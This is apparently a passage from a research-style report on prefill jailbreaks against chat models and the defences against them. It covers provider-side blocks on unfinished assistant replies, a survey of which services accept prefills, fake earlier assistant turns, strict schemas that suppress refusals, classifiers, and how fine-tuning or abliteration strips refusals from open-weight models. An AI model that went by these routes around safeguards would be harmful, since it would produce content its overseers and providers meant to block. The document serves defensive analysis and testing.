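| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | Inserting a marker partway through a reply | Whoever runs the model, or a developer whose API allows it |
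| Sample exchanges | Control of the earlier messages | Any developer building on the model |
| Probe on the request | Reading activations before the reply | Whoever runs the model |
| Separate classifier | The text of the request | A provider or developer |

None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without J-Anchor, the checks or the samples. Removing recovery training, by contrast, takes at least some further training. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method for servers that the operator controls, where even a customer who can prefill a reply cannot switch off the checks.

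## What can providers do, and what remains for downloadable models?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent forced openings with one check on each incoming request. Someone who downloads a model controls the software around it, so they can leave that check out.

### Rejecting an unfinished reply

A program that calls a chat model sends a list of messages, each labelled as the system's, the user's or the assistant's. If the last message is labelled as the assistant's, a service that supports prefilling has the model continue it. Other services check the label and return an error before the model runs. The check takes almost no computing time. Because it ignores the wording, it stops affirmations, titles and numbered steps equally well, along with openings nobody has tried yet.

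With this check in place, the model writes the first word of every reply itself, at the position where safety training makes refusals most likely. Customers can no longer force a bad opening, but the check does not improve how the model responds to one. In the earlier toy example, 90% of replies that did not open with a refusal turned harmful, and that rate would stay the same.

Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 (*Claude Platform*, 2026). Its later models also reject prefills. The error message includes the sentence "The conversation must end with a user message" (*Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also return an error (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*), and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even when its reasoning is switched off (*Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*).

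Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers 16 current models, of which only Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts a prefill, and only with reasoning off. The guide attributes the change to models becoming more capable and better at following instructions, which has made prefilling unnecessary for most of its former uses. The change also blocks forced openings, whether or not that was part of the reason.

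Some older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5, also still accept prefills. Anthropic can prevent this by retiring them, but only where it controls access. For example, it has retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own API, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which sell access to several companies' models, still offer it.

Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also rejected requests that change the temperature. A high temperature can make a model start, by chance, with something other than its usual refusal, so this restriction removes another way for customers to influence the first words of a response.

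### Which services accept a prefill

Other companies have made different choices. *Sockpuppeting*, a 2026 test by the security vendor TrendAI, recorded which services accepted prefills at the time. The table combines its findings with documentation from companies that offer prefilling.

| Service | Prefill accepted? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | No | Anthropic's guides |
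| OpenAI | No | TrendAI's test |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a proxy | TrendAI's test |
| Amazon Bedrock, for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 | No | TrendAI's test |
| Google Vertex AI | Yes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, no for Claude Opus 4.6 | TrendAI's test |
| DeepSeek | Yes, in a beta setting | DeepSeek's documentation |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes, for many models | Alibaba Cloud's documentation |
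| Moonshot AI and Mistral | Yes | The companies' guides |

TrendAI's test shows that a model's exposure to prefills can depend on which service a customer uses to reach it, though the companies tested may have changed their rules since. OpenAI's own service rejected prefills, but GPT-4o accepted them through Azure. Bedrock protected two open-weight models, but anyone can download those models and prefill them on their own computer. A company that switches hosts, or puts another service between its software and the model, therefore needs to test again whether prefills get through.

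The block can also break programs that accidentally end a conversation with an assistant message. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes sessions with Claude 4.6 models that ran normally for several turns and then failed with this error. The user suspected that the tool had put an assistant message last. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, describes a fix in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Its software adds a user message when a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefilling.

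### What developers lose and what replaces it

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to developers. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response* said that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve a disappointing result, and that prefilling helped a model stay in character during role-play. Even then, prefilling was unavailable with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before the answer. Anthropic now suggests a replacement for each common use of prefilling.

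| Purpose of the prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A fixed format, such as JSON | Structured outputs, or an instruction to follow the format |
| Sorting items into categories | A list of permitted labels |
| No introductory sentence | An instruction to answer directly |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message with the last words and a request to continue |
| Reminding the model of earlier information | The same reminder in a user message |
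| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request |

In the last use, some developers forced an opening because a model had refused a harmless request. The same technique works as a jailbreak when the request is harmful. Anthropic responds that Claude now judges much better when to refuse. If a model still refuses a harmless question, such as how to stop a computer process, a developer can rephrase the request but can no longer write the start of the answer.

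Structured outputs are the closest replacement for a prefilled brace. The developer supplies a schema, a description of the fields that the reply must contain and the kind of value each can hold. Features of this kind generally work by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break the schema. If *A* is the set of tokens still allowed, the probability of an allowed token *v* becomes

*P*′(*v*) = *P*(*v*) / Σ *P*(*u*),

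where the sum runs over every token *u* in *A*, and all other tokens get a probability of 0. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "Here" 70% of the time, "I" 25% of the time and an opening brace 5% of the time. If the schema allows only the brace, its probability rises to 100%, and the reply begins as it would have with a prefill.

A schema gives the developer more control over the format than a prefill did, because it applies to the whole reply. It is less convenient for free text such as a poem or a character's voice. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on Fable 5.2, and Anthropic tells them to check the output in their own code.

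A required format can also leave a model little room to refuse. If a field accepts only "soup" or "stew", the model can't write "I can't share this recipe" there, as it could in a text field. In the multiple-choice study described earlier, an instruction to answer with a single letter made refusals much less likely. Providers should therefore test refusals with structured outputs switched on, and developers can include a label for declining among the allowed answers.

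With a prefill, the model continues from the last word of its own turn. A request to continue an interrupted reply puts the same words in the user's message, so the model starts a new turn. It may repeat a phrase or add an introduction, which is a nuisance when the text is code, but it also has another chance to refuse. This is probably safer, because in the experiments with a second assistant marker, models often refused harmful text once they were back at the start of a turn.

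### Openings that the block does not reach

The check on the last label does not stop requested openings, which arrive in an ordinary user message, but the model can decline to write them. The toy example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that the model writes the requested opening, and suppose it refuses at once whenever it doesn't. The rate of harmful replies is then

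*q* × 0.90 + (1 − *q*) × 0.01.

If the model writes the opening itself 20% of the time, 18.8% of replies are harmful, compared with 90% when somebody forces the opening. If it writes the opening 5% of the time, 5.5% are harmful. The provider can reduce this frequency, *q*, by teaching the model to recognise such requests. It also has a reason to train the model to recover from a bad opening, even if it blocks prefills. If that training lowered the 90% rate to 10%, 2.8% of replies would be harmful at *q* = 20%.

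Banning requests for a specific opening would be impractical. Anthropic's own replacement for some prefills is an instruction about how the reply should start, and many harmless requests include such an instruction, such as asking for a letter that begins "Dear Ms Okafor". Software can also convert an old prefill into an instruction to start with the same words. The program that used the prefill keeps working, but the model can now refuse the instruction.

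Anthropic confirms that customers can also still add complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Agno's repair relies on this by adding a user message after an unfinished reply, which turns the reply into a finished earlier turn. A customer could also write a turn in which the assistant appears to have agreed to something. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5 tested inserted turns rather than prefills.

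Fable 5.2 limits some of these edits. Each block of its reasoning is valid only if everything before it in the conversation stays the same. If a program changes an earlier message and then sends the later reasoning back, the API returns an error by default. This makes it harder to combine the model's real reasoning with an altered history, but someone can still write a conversation that contains no reasoning blocks.

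### Classifiers before and after the model

A provider can add classifiers, which are separate models that check the request before the main model answers or the reply before it reaches the user. Classifiers can catch a harmful request whether it comes with a forced opening, a requested opening or neither.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 include classifiers that can decline a request. The API reports such a refusal in a status field separate from the reply's text. A forced opening or a strict schema controls only the text, so neither can prevent the refusal.

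For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists five reasons for declining a request: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. It warns that harmless work can also trigger the last reason. Developers can switch on an automatic fallback that sends requests declined for cyber harm or help with building competing models to the older Sonnet 5. The fallback does not retry requests declined for the other three reasons.

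A model can help keep any harmful details in its reasoning from reaching the user by declining attempts to extract that reasoning. Sonnet 5.5 also returns empty reasoning blocks by default, though a developer can ask for a summary.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* argues that researchers may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice by testing models without the filters that normally surround them. This is a fair criticism of figures for hosted services, though a technique that one filter detects may get past another. The study also found that filters could better balance recall (the share of harmful requests they catch) and precision (the share of their alarms that are correct).

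A stricter filter catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a strict setting, the filter catches 950 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct. With a looser setting, it catches only 700 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about 41% of its 1,699 alarms are correct. Which setting is better depends on how much damage a missed request could do and how much a false alarm inconveniences a customer.

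If a service keeps prefilling, its filter needs to check the request and the prefill together to have the same information as the model. Suppose lentil soup recipes were forbidden, and a user sent the request "Please finish this" with the prefill "Lentil Soup for Four". A filter that checked only the request would find nothing forbidden, and one that checked only the model's new words might find some quantities without the name of the dish.

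A service could instead accept only prefills without content, such as an opening brace. This would preserve the most common formatting use and rule out affirmations, titles and completed steps. It would protect less than a full block, because even a prefill without content can make a refusal less likely.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures restricts a person who runs an open-weight model. TrendAI reports that Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three widely used programs for running such models, do not check the order of messages by default.

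An organisation that runs an open-weight model for other people can still protect it by adding the missing check, putting classifiers around the model and withholding the parameters from customers. Those customers then face much the same barriers as customers of a closed service. But the organisation has to set up these protections itself, and anyone who wants to avoid them can download the same model.

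A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its parameters. The argument for strengthening them is that forcing an opening takes one line of text, while removing a defence by further training takes data, suitable hardware and some skill. Many people who run these models never change the parameters, including companies that build them into products and may not know that prefilling is a risk. A model that has learned to recover from a bad opening is safer in all those products, even if the companies do nothing.

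Such safeguards are hard to rely on because someone who can edit a model can usually remove them. In the tests described earlier, a short round of further training undid seven defences in a small model, and abliteration removed most refusals from larger ones. Only one person has to do this, because they can publish the edited model for everyone else to download.

The value of a built-in defence therefore depends on who is trying to get past it and what they want. Suppose 1,000 people try a forced opening for a harmful purpose, and a better-trained model refuses them all. If 900 give up and 100 find an edited copy, the defence has prevented 90% of the misuse. That helps a lot against harassment or fraud, where the damage grows with the number of people involved. It helps much less against biological weapons, where one capable and determined person could be enough, and such a person is the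 least likely to give up.

Developers of open-weight models also cannot correct a mistake after release as a hosted service can. Anthropic could change its API for new models and withdraw old ones. A developer that has published a model's parameters can release a better version, but copies of the old one stay in use. It is therefore most useful to test for the weakness before release, using varied forced openings and further training on harmful data.

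Leaving hazardous material out of the training data would limit what a forced opening can draw out, even after someone has edited out the model's refusals, because a model can only produce what it has learned or can work out. But a user could still supply the missing material in the prompt or train the model on it. Leaving the material out would also do little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages.
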